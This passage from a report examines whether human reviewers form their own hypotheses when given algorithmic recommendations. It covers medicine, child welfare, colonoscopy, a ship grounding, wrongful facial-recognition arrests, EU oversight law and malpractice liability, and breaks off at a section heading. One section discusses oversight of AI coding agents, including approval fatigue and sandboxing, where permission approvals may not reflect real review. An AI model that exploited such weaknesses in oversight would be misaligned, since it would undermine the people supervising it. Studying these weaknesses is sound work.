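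Physicians also had to scroll down to see the AI's recommendations, and nobody recorded whether they did. A physician who differed from the AI may have reviewed its recommendations and rejected them, or may never have seen them.

Other physicians rated both sets of decisions, scoring the AI higher in 20.8 percent of visits, the treating physician higher in 11.3 percent, and the two equally in the rest. By these ratings, the disagreements made care worse more often than they made it better. But the raters knew which decisions came from the AI, and K Health employees took part in the rating. The sample also excluded 133 visits in which the AI was too unsure to make a full recommendation, so it provides little evidence about the cases where a physician's own ideas would matter most.

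The treating physicians did better when the patient's story changed during the conversation. The AI's recommendations came from the intake questions and didn't change afterward. In such visits the physician has evidence that the system lacks, and that evidence can suggest a new hypothesis even after she has seen the system's recommendation.

### Child-welfare workers who overrode wrong scores

A software error in Pennsylvania gave researchers a set of wrong recommendations in real cases, which they could not have created ethically. Call workers at Allegheny County's child-welfare hotline decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county introduced a tool that gives each report a risk score from 1 to 20. If the estimated risk that a child will have to leave home is high enough, the tool labels the case a "mandatory" investigation, and the worker needs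 a supervisor's approval to skip it. The county later discovered that the tool had been miscalculating some of its inputs.

De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones workers had seen. Workers opened an investigation in 66 percent of the cases that the tool had labeled mandatory, and in 57 percent of the cases where that label was a mistake. Their decisions followed the correct score, which they had never seen, more closely than the one they saw.

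The workers were especially good at spotting scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60 percent of those that should have scored higher and about 30 percent of the others. The outcomes supported their judgment, since after investigating, the county offered services in more than half of the underestimated cases, compared with 15 percent of the others in that range. The workers were worse at discounting scores that were too high, and did so clearly only in the highest range.

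These results are strong evidence that reviewers in a high-stakes job don't always follow algorithmic recommendations. The scores may still have influenced them, since the share of the highest-risk cases that workers investigated rose from 58 to 71 percent once the tool was in use. Most of the errors in the scores were also small, so a case mistakenly labeled "mandatory" often had a fairly high correct score, and investigating it may have been reasonable.

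De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that workers could catch the errors because they had heard or read the allegation itself, could look up the family's records, and had done the job for years without a score. New workers who have never worked without the tool might do worse. The form of the advice may also have helped. A worker can't tell from a score of 17 whether a child is going hungry, living with a violent adult or caught up in a custody dispute. She still has to work out what is happening in the family, whereas a doctor who reads "atrial fibrillation" already has an explanation.

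*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomized trial covering 4,681 children in an American county. Teams of about five social workers met each morning to decide which child welfare reports to investigate, and they could consult an algorithmic score for a randomly chosen set of families. Hospital admissions for injuries were 21 percent lower among children whose teams had access to the score.

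The teams achieved this without investigating more families or favoring those with high scores. They seem to have become better at choosing which families to investigate for other reasons. Investigators, who did not know the scores, found injuries in about 11 percent of the children they visited when the team had the tool and 6 percent when it did not.

Grimon and Mills searched the teams' discussion notes and found that teams with the score available more often mentioned siblings or custody (up 4.1 percentage points) and more often used words about timing and change, such as "new" and "prior" (up 4.3 points). The score summarized the family's history, so the teams may have had more attention left for the current allegation and for what had changed at home.

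If that reading is right, an algorithm's output can broaden what reviewers consider. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence on injuries. The increase for siblings and custody just misses the usual standard of statistical significance, and Grimon and Mills chose the word groups based on how they expected the tool to shift attention. A note that mentions custody also doesn't show that anyone formed a new explanation. And because the teams discussed each family together, one member could raise a possibility that the score had led another to overlook.

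### Comments on a plan the clinician has already written

Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, has tried the critiquing approach on a large scale. Its patients mostly see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship. Each time an officer finishes a section of the patient's record, a tool called AI Consult sends the entries to a language model. The model returns a green mark for no concern, a yellow one for advice that the officer can ignore, or a red alert that she must read before continuing. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) compared officers with and without the tool over 39,849 visits. The researchers came mainly from Penda and OpenAI, whose model the tool used.

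Independent physicians who rated the records found 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors among officers with the tool. Based on the published figures, about 29 percent of visits with the tool had a diagnostic error, compared with about 35 percent without it. Officers with the tool also made 32 percent fewer errors in taking patients' histories, so they apparently sought more information. Seeking less is one sign that people have stopped forming their own hypotheses.

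Part of the improvement may be in the records rather than the care, because the raters worked from what officers had written and the tool reminded officers to write things down. When Penda phoned patients afterward, 3.8 percent of those in the AI group and 4.3 percent of the others said they were not feeling better, a difference that could be due to chance. Hindustan Times' *AI is neither poison nor panacea for doctors* reports a similar outcome from a 2026 trial in Kenya, in which the AI improved diagnoses but did not significantly reduce treatment failure.

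At the start of the study, 45 percent of visits in the AI group drew a red alert on the officer's first attempt, written before the model had commented. By the end, 35 percent did. Korom and colleagues conclude that officers had learned from the alerts and improved their own practice, the opposite of losing skill. Officers may also have simply learned what the tool checked for, since a missing temperature or blood pressure was enough to trigger an alert. Penda also kept adjusting the tool in the early weeks, which alone could have changed the number of alerts.

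An officer who uses AI Consult has to enter a diagnosis before the model comments on it, but by then the model has already commented on her notes. A red alert about a question she forgot to ask can point toward a diagnosis, so the one she enters may not be entirely her own.

Penda also learned that the timing of a comment affects whether officers act on it. The developers first considered having the model review a visit when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then the officer had often told the patient what would happen next and was uncomfortable about taking it back. An earlier version gave feedback only when officers requested it. They used it in about 60 percent of visits and often ignored correct advice.

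The study can't show how officers respond to bad advice. Nobody planted errors in the alerts, and Korom and colleagues don't report how often officers changed a correct diagnosis because of a mistaken alert. They say only that Penda's safety reports contained no case in which the tool's advice caused harm.

### Approving what an AI agent does

Programmers who use AI coding agents review recommendations much faster. These agents edit files and run commands, and by default they ask permission for actions that could do damage. Anthropic reported in *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) that users of its agent, Claude Code, approve 93 percent of these requests.

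This approval rate, like the clinicians' 84 percent, doesn't show whether reviewers catch harmful suggestions. Most requests are for routine steps, such as running a test, and a careful programmer would approve them. Suppose one request in 100 would do harm. A user who approves 93 of every 100 requests may have refused the harmful one and six that she merely disliked, or she may have refused seven harmless ones and approved the harmful one.

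Anthropic doesn't treat the rate as proof of careful review. In *Beyond permission prompts* (2025), it warned of "approval fatigue", in which people who constantly click "approve" stop paying attention to what they are approving. Its remedy was to confine the agent to a closed-off part of the computer, where it can do little damage and needs permission less often. This cut permission requests by 84 percent in the company's own use. Fewer requests leave users more time to review each one, but the company did not report whether they caught more harmful ones.

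According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), new users let Claude Code act without asking in about 20 percent of sessions, and users with long experience do so in more than 40 percent. But experienced users interrupt the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for newer users. They seem to have moved from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in. An interruption could mean that the user has spotted a mistake, or only that she has changed her mind about what she wants.

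Neither measure is good evidence of whether users form their own hypotheses. A user who approves a permission request agrees that the agent may run a command, not that its diagnosis is right. An engineer could sensibly approve all 40 steps of a repair because each is harmless, without considering whether the agent has found the real cause of the crash. To measure independent hypotheses, a developer would have to record what the engineer thought the cause was before the agent offered its explanation.

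### Losing a skill and not using it

A reviewer who offers no alternative to a recommendation may have lost the ability to think of one, or she may have stopped looking because the system usually finds the answer. If she has only stopped looking, she should think of alternatives again when the system is off, but if her ability has faded, she will think of fewer even when she tries. An organization can get reviewers to look for alternatives again by changing how it displays recommendations, but restoring a faded ability requires practice without them.

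The best-known evidence of lost skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software marks suspicious spots on the live video. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a randomized trial in which the software raised the share of patients in whom doctors found an adenoma from 40.4 to 54.8 percent.

In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń and colleagues examined how well doctors perform without AI once they are used to it. Four Polish centers introduced AI at the end of 2021 and afterward used it on some days and not on others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Doctors found adenomas in 28.4 percent of 795 patients before and 22.4 percent of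 648 after. The 95 percent confidence interval for this 6-point drop is about 1.6 to 10.5 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

The study compared periods before and after the change, so anything else that changed at the centers over those months could also have lowered the rate. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, pointed out in a reply that the number of colonoscopies had nearly doubled. The centers performed 795 in the earlier period and 1,382 in the later one, counting those done with AI, and doctors find fewer adenomas when they are tired or hurried.

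The colonoscopies with AI also give reason for doubt. Doctors found adenomas in about 25 percent of those patients, a lower share than before the centers had any AI. Since the software usually raises detection, something else may have lowered rates in the later period, such as a heavier workload or patients with fewer adenomas. The doctors may also have become worse, with the software making up only part of the loss. A comparison with similar centers that never introduced AI would have helped separate these explanations. *Augmentation or erosion?* treats the result as a signal for further research and says such evidence doesn't establish how large or lasting the effect is.

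Even if AI did cause the drop, the doctors may not have lost a skill. Each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and three months is a short time to forget how to recognize an adenoma. They may have grown used to a marker on the screen and looked less closely on days when there was none. In that case the detection rate should recover after a few weeks without AI, which Budzyń and colleagues did not test. Similarly, but over a shorter period, participants in the heart-sound experiment could still hear murmurs on their own but gave up correct answers when the AI disagreed.

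Like breast screening, colonoscopy is a search for one kind of thing, so the study does not directly measure hypothesis generation. To test for a lasting loss of hypotheses, researchers could have doctors list possible diagnoses for a set of cases before their hospital introduces AI, after a year of using it, and after a month without it. Doctors at hospitals without AI would do the same. A drop that disappeared after the month off would suggest disuse, while one that remained would suggest lost ability. No study described here has used this design.

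Trainees are more at risk than experienced doctors. The hotline workers in Allegheny County learned to read family records before they saw a score, and doctors who trained on ECG tracings without a computer's interpretation learned to consider early beats. A trainee who has always seen that interpretation may never learn to do so. A before-and-after comparison like the one in Poland can't detect this, because she has no earlier period without the interpretation to compare.

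### What users say about their own thinking

Surveys can cover many kinds of work that have no records of right and wrong answers. In *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (2025), Lee and colleagues from Carnegie Mellon University and Microsoft surveyed 319 people who used generative AI at work and collected 936 examples of tasks they had used it for. People who were more confident in the AI reported less critical thinking, while people who were more confident in themselves reported more.

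Respondents also said they spent less effort gathering information and solving problems, and more verifying the AI's output and fitting it to their needs. This resembles a shift from coming up with answers to judging an answer already given. If their description is accurate, people who generate fewer hypotheses might not feel that they are thinking less, because checking also takes effort.

The link with confidence doesn't show that trusting an AI makes people think less. Respondents chose their own examples and rated their own confidence and thinking. When a task is easy, such as rewording an email, they have good reason both to trust the AI and to think little about the result. The survey also covered users of generative AI in general, most of whom had asked for help with their own work, unlike officials who must approve recommendations they never requested.

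In a more recent survey, all the responding clinical officers in Penda's AI group said that AI Consult had improved the care they gave, and 75 percent called the effect "substantial". The ratings of their records support the direction of the effect they reported. But the officers could not have known about errors that neither they nor the tool had caught, and the phone calls showed no clear benefit to patients. The officers were also describing a tool that their employer had built and was encouraging them to use.

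A doctor can't report that she failed to think of early beats when reading a tracing. Self-report works better for other parts of the process, such as whether she trusts the printout, whether reading tracings now takes less effort, or whether she skipped one because the waiting room was full.

Reported trust can also differ from behavior, as it did for the radiologists who followed AI advice that they had rated lower in quality. In an experiment by Ba Srada and colleagues, 121 health care providers assessed simulated online patients for strep throat, using either a familiar scoring rule or an AI. They trusted two of the AI displays slightly less than the scoring rule, yet agreed with the AI more. Their trust ratings better matched how often they sought more information. For patients whom the AI judged not to have the infection, they ordered a confirming test about half the time with those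 displays and 30 percent of the time with the scoring rule. The extra tests were unnecessary because the AI was always right in this experiment, but they could have caught the mistakes of a less accurate system.

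## Accident reports and investigated cases

After a shipwreck or a wrongful arrest, investigators can question everyone involved and obtain documents that a survey could not. We can ask five questions about each case: what the system proposed, what else could have explained the situation, what evidence supported that alternative, who could have raised it, and why nobody did. Of the cases below, only the one involving a ship has an independent accident report. Accounts of the arrests come from court papers and the press, with much of the detail supplied by lawyers for the people arrested.

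### The grounding of the Royal Majesty

On June 10, 1995, the cruise ship Royal Majesty ran aground near Nantucket, Massachusetts, on its way from Bermuda to Boston with 1,509 people on board. It was about 17 miles from where its officers thought it was. No one was injured, but damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), the report of the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), traces the error to a loose cable.

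The cable connected the GPS receiver to its antenna. About an hour out of Bermuda, the receiver lost the satellites and switched to dead reckoning, which estimates position from the ship's speed and heading but ignores drift. The receiver chirped for one second and displayed two small abbreviations in the chart room, behind the officers' usual position. The autopilot did not detect the change, so the map on the radar screen kept showing the ship on course while wind and sea pushed it west.

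The officers could accept the position the system proposed or suspect that the GPS had failed. They knew that it could fail, and they had seen the abbreviations before. But earlier failures had usually come with a loud alarm and a jumping map, so silence seemed to mean that the GPS was working. This time the alarm could not sound, because it was set to go off when the GPS position differed by more than 200 meters from the autopilot's own dead reckoning, and both were now calculating from the same speed and heading.

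The officers' other checks had the same flaw. Every hour they marked the ship's position on a paper chart, but they took that position from the GPS. When the captain compared the chart with the radar map, the two agreed because both depended on the same receiver. The ship also had an independent radio navigation receiver, called Loran-C. The chief officer testified that he compared it with the GPS at 5 and 6 p.m. and found the positions about a mile apart. If the ship drifted steadily, the gap at 5 p.m. would have been about 14 miles. The NTSB concluded that nobody was deliberately cross-checking the GPS against the Loran-C.

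At about 6:45 p.m. the chief officer saw a radar echo where he expected the buoy at the entrance to the Boston shipping lanes. The echo probably came from another buoy, 15 miles from the right one, which he couldn't see because of glare on the water. He told the captain that the ship had passed the entrance buoy.

The second officer took over at 8 p.m. and never saw the next buoy. Lookouts reported a yellow light, then high red lights, and later blue and white water ahead. The red lights were on Nantucket and can't normally be seen from the shipping lanes. The second officer acknowledged the reports and did nothing. When the captain asked about the buoy, he said he had seen it. He later testified that he had checked the GPS and that "perhaps the radar did not reflect the buoy".

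If that testimony is accurate, the second officer was still forming hypotheses, but only about the buoy, and he explained its absence without questioning the displayed position. He gave this explanation after the accident, when he had to account for a false report to his captain, so it may be an excuse rather than a memory.

The captain was well placed to raise the alternative. He asked three times about the first buoy and twice about the second. Seeing a buoy by eye is evidence that doesn't depend on the GPS, but the answers he got were wrong. The second officer had set the only radar in use to a six-mile range. When the ship lurched, the captain ran to the bridge, turned on a second radar with a 12-mile range and saw Nantucket less than ten miles away.

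The NTSB's statement of probable cause includes the officers' overreliance on automation, poor training, the design of the bridge system and the second officer's failure to act on the signs. The NTSB compares the crew's dependence on an alarm to that of the pilots in a 1987 airliner crash, who apparently relied on a warning system instead of checking the wing flaps themselves.

### The arrest of Robert Williams

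In 2018 a shoplifter took several watches from a store in Detroit. The following March, the Michigan State Police ran a still from the store's video through facial recognition software and sent back a lead, an expired driver's license photo of Robert Williams. Detroit police arrested him in January 2020 in front of his wife and daughters and held him for 30 hours. *Williams v. City of Detroit*, a case summary by the American Civil Liberties Union, which represented Williams, calls this the first publicly reported wrongful arrest from a false match.

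The other explanation was that the thief only looked like Williams. According to the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2024), Williams was driving home from work outside Detroit at the time of the theft, and the detective did nothing to find out where he had been. The complaint is one side's account, but ClickOnDetroit's *‘Shoddy investigative work’* (2020) reported that Detroit's police chief also blamed "shoddy investigative work" when he apologized.

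The detective took over the case two months after the match, when Williams had already been identified as a possible suspect. Police put Williams's photo in a lineup and showed it to a security contractor who had not been in the store and had only watched the same video. The detective then applied for a warrant. According to the ACLU, he left out facts that would have shown the magistrate how unreliable the match and the lineup were. The magistrate therefore had less reason to ask for more evidence.

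A lineup adds little independent evidence when software has chosen the suspect for his resemblance to the thief. Suppose, with invented figures, that a suspect has a 50 percent chance of being guilty before the lineup and that a witness would pick a guilty man 80 percent of the time. If police found the suspect through a tip, the witness might pick him only 10 percent of the time if he is innocent, so being picked raises the probability of guilt to 89 percent. An innocent man found by facial recognition will look much like the thief, and the witness might pick him 60 percent of the time. Being picked then raises the probability of guilt to only 57 percent. The ACLU's *Summary of Detroit Facial Recognition Settlement Agreement (Williams v. City of Detroit)* (2024) calls this combination of facial recognition and a lineup "essentially" a rigged lineup.

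White (2024) reports in *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect* that Detroit agreed to pay Williams $300,000. The city also accepted new rules, which a federal court can enforce for four years. Police may no longer hold a lineup based on a facial recognition match alone, and a match plus a lineup is never enough for an arrest warrant. The detective must document independent evidence and get two supervisors to sign off.

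Investigators must also record how many other photos of the matched person were in the database but did not come up in the search. If the database holds six photos of a man and the software returned only one, that is a reason to doubt the match. The rules make detectives look for evidence that would be different if someone else had committed the crime, though detectives don't have to name another suspect.

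### When a match passes between organizations

In a Maryland bank fraud case described by ACLU of Georgia, a bank investigator sent a suspect's image to an email list, where someone ran it through facial recognition and replied with the name of a woman who lived in Oklahoma. The investigator told police in one county that facial recognition had identified her, but not who had run the search or how. Police in two other counties read only that the suspect had been "recognized" as a suspect in the first county's investigation, with no mention of facial recognition.

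A detective in the second or third county therefore had what looked like a person's recognition of her, supported by another police force's suspicion, but both came from the same search. In nearly all the experiments described earlier, reviewers knew which advice came from a machine, but nobody had told these detectives about the software, so they had no reason to consider a software error. They could still have checked whether she had been in Maryland. According to the ACLU's account, none of them did, although her social media posts placed her in Oklahoma.

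The same thing can happen at the next step, when police ask a court for a warrant. A lawyer for the Innocence Project told The Daily Record (2026) that officers who don't disclose a facial recognition lead are in effect hiding the unreliable step in the investigation.

The Jacksonville Sheriff's Office in Florida investigated the sale of a stolen car in a parking lot in April 2025. Software flagged Jalil Richardson as an "85 percent match", and the witness and his brother then viewed a photo lineup. Reason's *He Spent Over 80 Days in Jail After Florida Cops Arrested Him* (2026) reports that Richardson lived 400 miles away in North Carolina and that time cards showed him at work during the sale. He spent 33 days in jail in North Carolina and 53 in Jacksonville before prosecutors dropped the charges. He says he lost his job, his house and custody of two of his children.

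The sheriff's office denies that facial recognition was the deciding factor, but Reason could identify only one other investigative step, the lineup. The similarity score may have made the match seem stronger than it was. A score of 85 percent does not mean an 85 percent chance of guilt, because a large database can contain several people who resemble the suspect and may not contain the suspect at all.

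A Washington Post investigation, summarized in the Online Journalism Awards' *Arrested by AI*, found that at least 15 police departments in 12 states had arrested people after a facial recognition match without any independent evidence, in most cases against their own policies. Officers often treated their own comparison of the faces as confirmation of the match. Fortune (2025) reports that in most cases police also failed to gather basic information such as alibis and ignored contradictory evidence.

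### Missing alternatives and ignored ones

As far as the evidence allows, the table separates reviewers who had no other explanation in mind from those who ignored or rejected one.

| Reviewer | Evidence against the system's answer | Response | Likely failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chief officer | He could not see the buoy | Took the radar echo for it | Had no alternative in mind |
| Second officer | Missing buoy, red lights, discolored water | Kept to the displayed position | Unclear whether he thought of a GPS failure |
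| Detroit detective | Williams's whereabouts, unchecked | Sought a warrant | Did not test an obvious alternative |
| Jacksonville police | Distance and time cards | Arrest and 86 days in jail | Overruled the alternative, if they knew of the time cards |

The chief officer's mistake comes closest to a lost hypothesis. He had a radar echo where and when he expected a buoy, and nothing in his testimony indicates that he considered that it might be a different one. A navigator without a GPS position would have had more reason to ask which buoy it was.

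The wrongful arrests are better evidence of over-reliance because detectives know that a face recognition match can be wrong, and often have a written reminder. The ACLU of Maryland says that in most of the known cases, police had been warned that a match was not enough. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) describes a lawsuit accusing a Kentucky detective, whose department allowed matches only as leads, of relying on a match alone to identify a man. The man later showed that he had not been at the bank.

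It is also unclear whether the match made the Detroit police abandon another hypothesis. They asked for a search five months after the theft because they couldn't identify the man in the video, so they may have had no other suspect.

The two failures need different remedies. Asking "which other buoy could this be?" might have helped the chief officer, but it would not have helped Richardson, whose time cards already supported another explanation. He needed someone with the authority to release him and a duty to check his alibi before he spent a month awaiting transfer to Florida. Similarly, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *AI facial recognition technology wrongly targets innocent citizen*, police held a British man, Alvi Choudhury, for 11 hours before anyone looked at his evidence that he was at work on the day of a burglary.

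### How hindsight changes the evidence

People tend to find an outcome more predictable once they know it, a tendency psychologists call hindsight bias. A reader who knows that the Royal Majesty was 17 miles off course sees the missing buoy as an obvious warning. The second officer was using a GPS that had worked well for more than three years, and the buoy might have been hard to spot.

Bayes's theorem gives a rough idea of how the evidence should have looked to him. Suppose that a large GPS error is present on one watch in 1,000, and that an officer whose position is right still misses a buoy one time in 20. If the position is wrong, he always misses it. The missing buoy then multiplies the odds of a GPS error by 20, which raises its probability from 0.1 to only about 2 percent. Suppose the red lights are 25 times as likely to be visible if the ship is off course. Together with the missing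 buoy, they raise the probability to about 33 percent. (These figures are invented, and the calculation treats the two signs as independent.)

Given these figures, the officer could reasonably have believed that the GPS was right even after the lookouts reported the lights. His failure to check is harder to defend. Changing the radar's range takes seconds, and running aground can kill many people or cause millions of dollars in damage, so checking was worthwhile even if the chance of a GPS error was only 2 percent. Hindsight makes his belief look more foolish than it was, but he had good reason to check at the time.

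Investigators also have to reconstruct what people were thinking from what they say afterward. The Detroit lawsuit ended in a settlement, which doesn't establish what the detective considered. Even a trial might not have shown whether he never thought of another suspect or thought of one and dismissed him.

### Which cases become known

The Post identified eight wrongful arrests, and the ACLU has counted at least 15 since 2019, according to Reason. Neither number can be turned into an error rate. Biometric Update's *Police use FRT in exactly the ways critics fear* reports that the Post also obtained records of more than 1,000 investigations that used facial recognition, but the eight arrests may not all have come from those investigations, and other wrongful arrests may remain undiscovered. Most departments don't have to disclose when they use the technology, and the Post found that authorities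 routinely failed to tell defendants about it.

Cases in which the reviewer did well are even harder to find, because no one sues when a detective checks a wrongly matched person's alibi and drops the lead. There may be many such cases. In *Plaintiff’s First Amended Complaint* (2021), Michael Oliver, who sued over another Detroit arrest by the same detective, quotes the police chief as saying that the software would misidentify people 96 percent of the time. The chief's remark was not a measurement, but if it was even roughly right, Detroit's detectives must have dropped most wrong matches, unless a great many wrongful arrests remain unknown.

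The audit required by the Williams settlement will fill only part of this gap. Under the *Final Order of Dismissal and Settlement Agreement* (2024), auditors must examine leads since 2017 that were followed by an arrest or a warrant, and determine whether the arrest had an independent basis. The audit could show how often police arrested people on a match alone, but not how often they rejected a wrong match, because it excludes leads that weren't followed by an arrest or a warrant.

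Selection may also make alibi checks look more effective than they are. Someone who was at work 400 miles away can prove that the police have the wrong person, so the error becomes known, but someone who was home alone a mile from the store may never be able to prove it. Checking alibis would have prevented many of the known wrongful arrests, but it might prevent a much smaller share of all wrongful arrests.

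None of these cases has a comparison group. Biometric Update's *Problem with police use of facial recognition isn’t with the biometrics* interprets the Post's findings as evidence of a problem with policing rather than with the software. Detectives might have neglected alibis just as often after a tip from an informant, and the Dutch civil servants described earlier followed human and algorithmic advice about equally. Researchers could test this by comparing police files in which the first suspect came from software with files in which the first suspect came from a person, and counting how many other suspects the police investigated in each.

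## What laws and liability rules ask of human reviewers

Under the Williams settlement, a Detroit detective needs evidence other than the face match before seeking an arrest warrant. Most general laws on human review require only a person who understands the system and can reject its output, even if that person never considers another answer. Malpractice law can also make rejecting the output risky.

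### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act puts its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems. According to *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025), these include systems used in medicine, hiring, credit scoring, education and public administration. Under the current text, which the European Commission's *Article 14* page reproduces, a provider must supply such a system in a form that enables the people who oversee it to do five things, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

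- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar

If the software that reads electrocardiograms in the emergency department counts as high-risk, the doctor must be able to learn that tremor can mislead it, keep in mind that she may trust it too much, and write down a different diagnosis from the printed one. She could have all three abilities and still have considered only atrial fibrillation.

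The awareness duty also assumes that knowing about the bias helps people resist it, but the evidence for this is mixed. The warning in Skitka's study reduced commission errors but not omission errors, and the physicians in Qazi and colleagues' study scored lower when given flawed recommendations, despite their training in AI.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act allows a stronger safeguard than it requires. The provider can build oversight measures into the system or identify measures for the deployer, the organization that uses it, to carry out. The provider of a diagnostic system could therefore hide its diagnosis until the doctor has entered her own.

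None of these duties applies yet. They were due to apply on August 2, 2026, but an amending law, the AI Omnibus, postponed them. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains that the amending law took effect on July 27, 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives December 2, 2027 as the new date for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include hiring and credit scoring. For high-risk AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices, the date is August 2, 2028.

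### Two people and one match

Article 14 has an extra rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in street video to a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have "separately verified and confirmed" it. The rule exists because an incorrect match can have significant consequences, according to the recital reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya.

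Two officers could satisfy the rule by looking at the same pair of photographs, each knowing that the software had matched them. The recital allows one of the two to be the person operating the system.

As an invented example, suppose each of two officers accepts 30 percent of false matches. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would accept only 9 percent. But the software chooses faces for their resemblance, and a close resemblance can mislead both officers. If half of the false matches are close look-alikes, and each officer accepts 55 percent of those and 5 percent of the rest, both will accept about 15 percent of all false matches. The share would probably be higher if the second officer knew that the first had accepted the match. A more independent check would use different evidence, such as where the matched person was at the time.

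The rule also exempts law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum uses where the two-person check is considered disproportionate under EU or national law. US police made the wrongful arrests described earlier, and the Act doesn't apply there, but a European country could exempt its own police from the check.

### Decisions that nobody really makes

Data protection law restricts decisions made without real human involvement. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects, such as the refusal of a loan. Exceptions apply when the decision is necessary for a contract, the law authorizes it or the person has explicitly consented to it. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention and contest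 the decision.

Under guidelines that European data protection authorities finalized in 2018, a bank cannot avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by having an employee click "approve" on every refusal. Human involvement has to be more than a token gesture, and the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. A lender's habit of deferring to the score can therefore bring the score under Article 22, even if an employee signs each refusal.

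The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the UK's version of Article 22. A decision now counts as solely automated if it has "no meaningful human involvement", and organizations must consider how far it relies on profiling. The new rules allow more solely automated decisions than before, but people can still ask for human intervention. The EU is considering changes to the GDPR. White & Case describe these changes as still under negotiation in July 2026.

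The duty to consider all the relevant data comes closest to requiring a reviewer to form hypotheses. A loan officer who reads the whole file may notice that the missed payments all date from one month and suspect a bank error. But she can also meet the duty by reading the file just to see whether it fits the score.

| Duty | What the reviewer needs | Does she need an answer of her own? |
|---|---|---|
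| Awareness of automation bias | Knowledge that she may over-rely | No |
| Power to disregard the output | The ability to say no | No |
| Two-person verification | A second person who also confirms the match | No, both may consider only the matched person |
| Meaningful human involvement | Authority and competence to change the decision | Only if changing it takes more than saying no |
| Williams settlement | Evidence from outside the match | No, but the evidence could point to someone else |

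The power to reject an algorithm's recommendation helps a loan officer more than a doctor, because a loan officer who rejects a refusal is left with approval, while a doctor who rejects a diagnosis still has to find another.

### Mock juries and the doctor who disagreed

A reviewer who is free to disregard a system may still have good reason to follow it. In *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*, Bettelheim (2026) reported in November on mock-jury research by Michael Bernstein of Brown University and his colleagues. *NEJM AI* had published the main experiment in June 2025, and Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes its design.

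More than 1,300 members of the public judged hypothetical lawsuits against a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a lung abnormality. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of five versions. In one version, the radiologist used no AI. In the other four, an AI had either flagged the abnormality or missed it too, and some participants also learned the AI's error rate.

In the brain bleed case, 56 percent of jurors sided with the patient when there was no AI, 50 percent when the AI had also missed the bleed, and 72.9 percent when the AI had flagged it. In the lung case, 78.7 percent sided with the patient when the AI had flagged the cancer. For the bleed, the share siding with the patient was about 17 percentage points higher when the radiologist overruled a correct flag than when the radiologist made the same mistake without AI.

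Bernstein suggests that people think AI "is magic and gets everything perfect". Jurors may also have reasoned, more sensibly, that a flag is a warning, which gives a radiologist a chance to correct her mistake that she wouldn't have had without AI. How much blame she deserves for dismissing it depends on how often the flags are false.

In these scenarios, the AI was right whenever it disagreed with the radiologist. A radiologist who correctly dismisses a false flag has no injured patient to sue her, so only mistaken disagreement is penalized. But she can't know in advance which of her disagreements are mistaken. Bernstein worries that doctors will order unnecessary scans to protect themselves.

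Telling jurors about the AI's errors made them more lenient. Brown University reports that when a radiologist and the AI both missed a bleed, the share of jurors who sided with the patient fell from half to a third if jurors knew how often the AI's negative results were wrong. Bernstein interprets the leniency as greater sympathy for radiologists who contradict the AI, but this radiologist had agreed with it. Bettelheim reports leniency more generally but gives no figure for radiologists who disagreed. Publishing error rates could therefore also make it legally safer to agree with the AI.

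### Reading the scan before seeing the flag

The same group tested a change in procedure in *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, later published in *Nature Health*. The 282 participants read about a radiologist who overruled a correct AI flag and missed a brain bleed. Of the 142 participants told that she had read the scan once, after seeing the flag, 106 (74.7 percent) sided with the patient. Of the 140 told that she had read it once without AI and again with it, 74 (52.9 percent) did. The difference is 22 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 11 to 33 points.

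The extra reading didn't help the patient, because the radiologist reached the same wrong answer both times, but jurors seem to have treated it as evidence of care. The experiment can't show whether they valued the second reading itself or her forming a view before she saw the flag, since no version had two readings with the flag visible. Bernstein told AJMC (2026) that reading twice takes longer but should lower liability when the radiologist misses something. A hospital could therefore have a legal reason to make doctors give their own answer before seeing the algorithm's, although the trials of that procedure found no clear gain in overall accuracy.

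### The same treatment, with and without the AI's support

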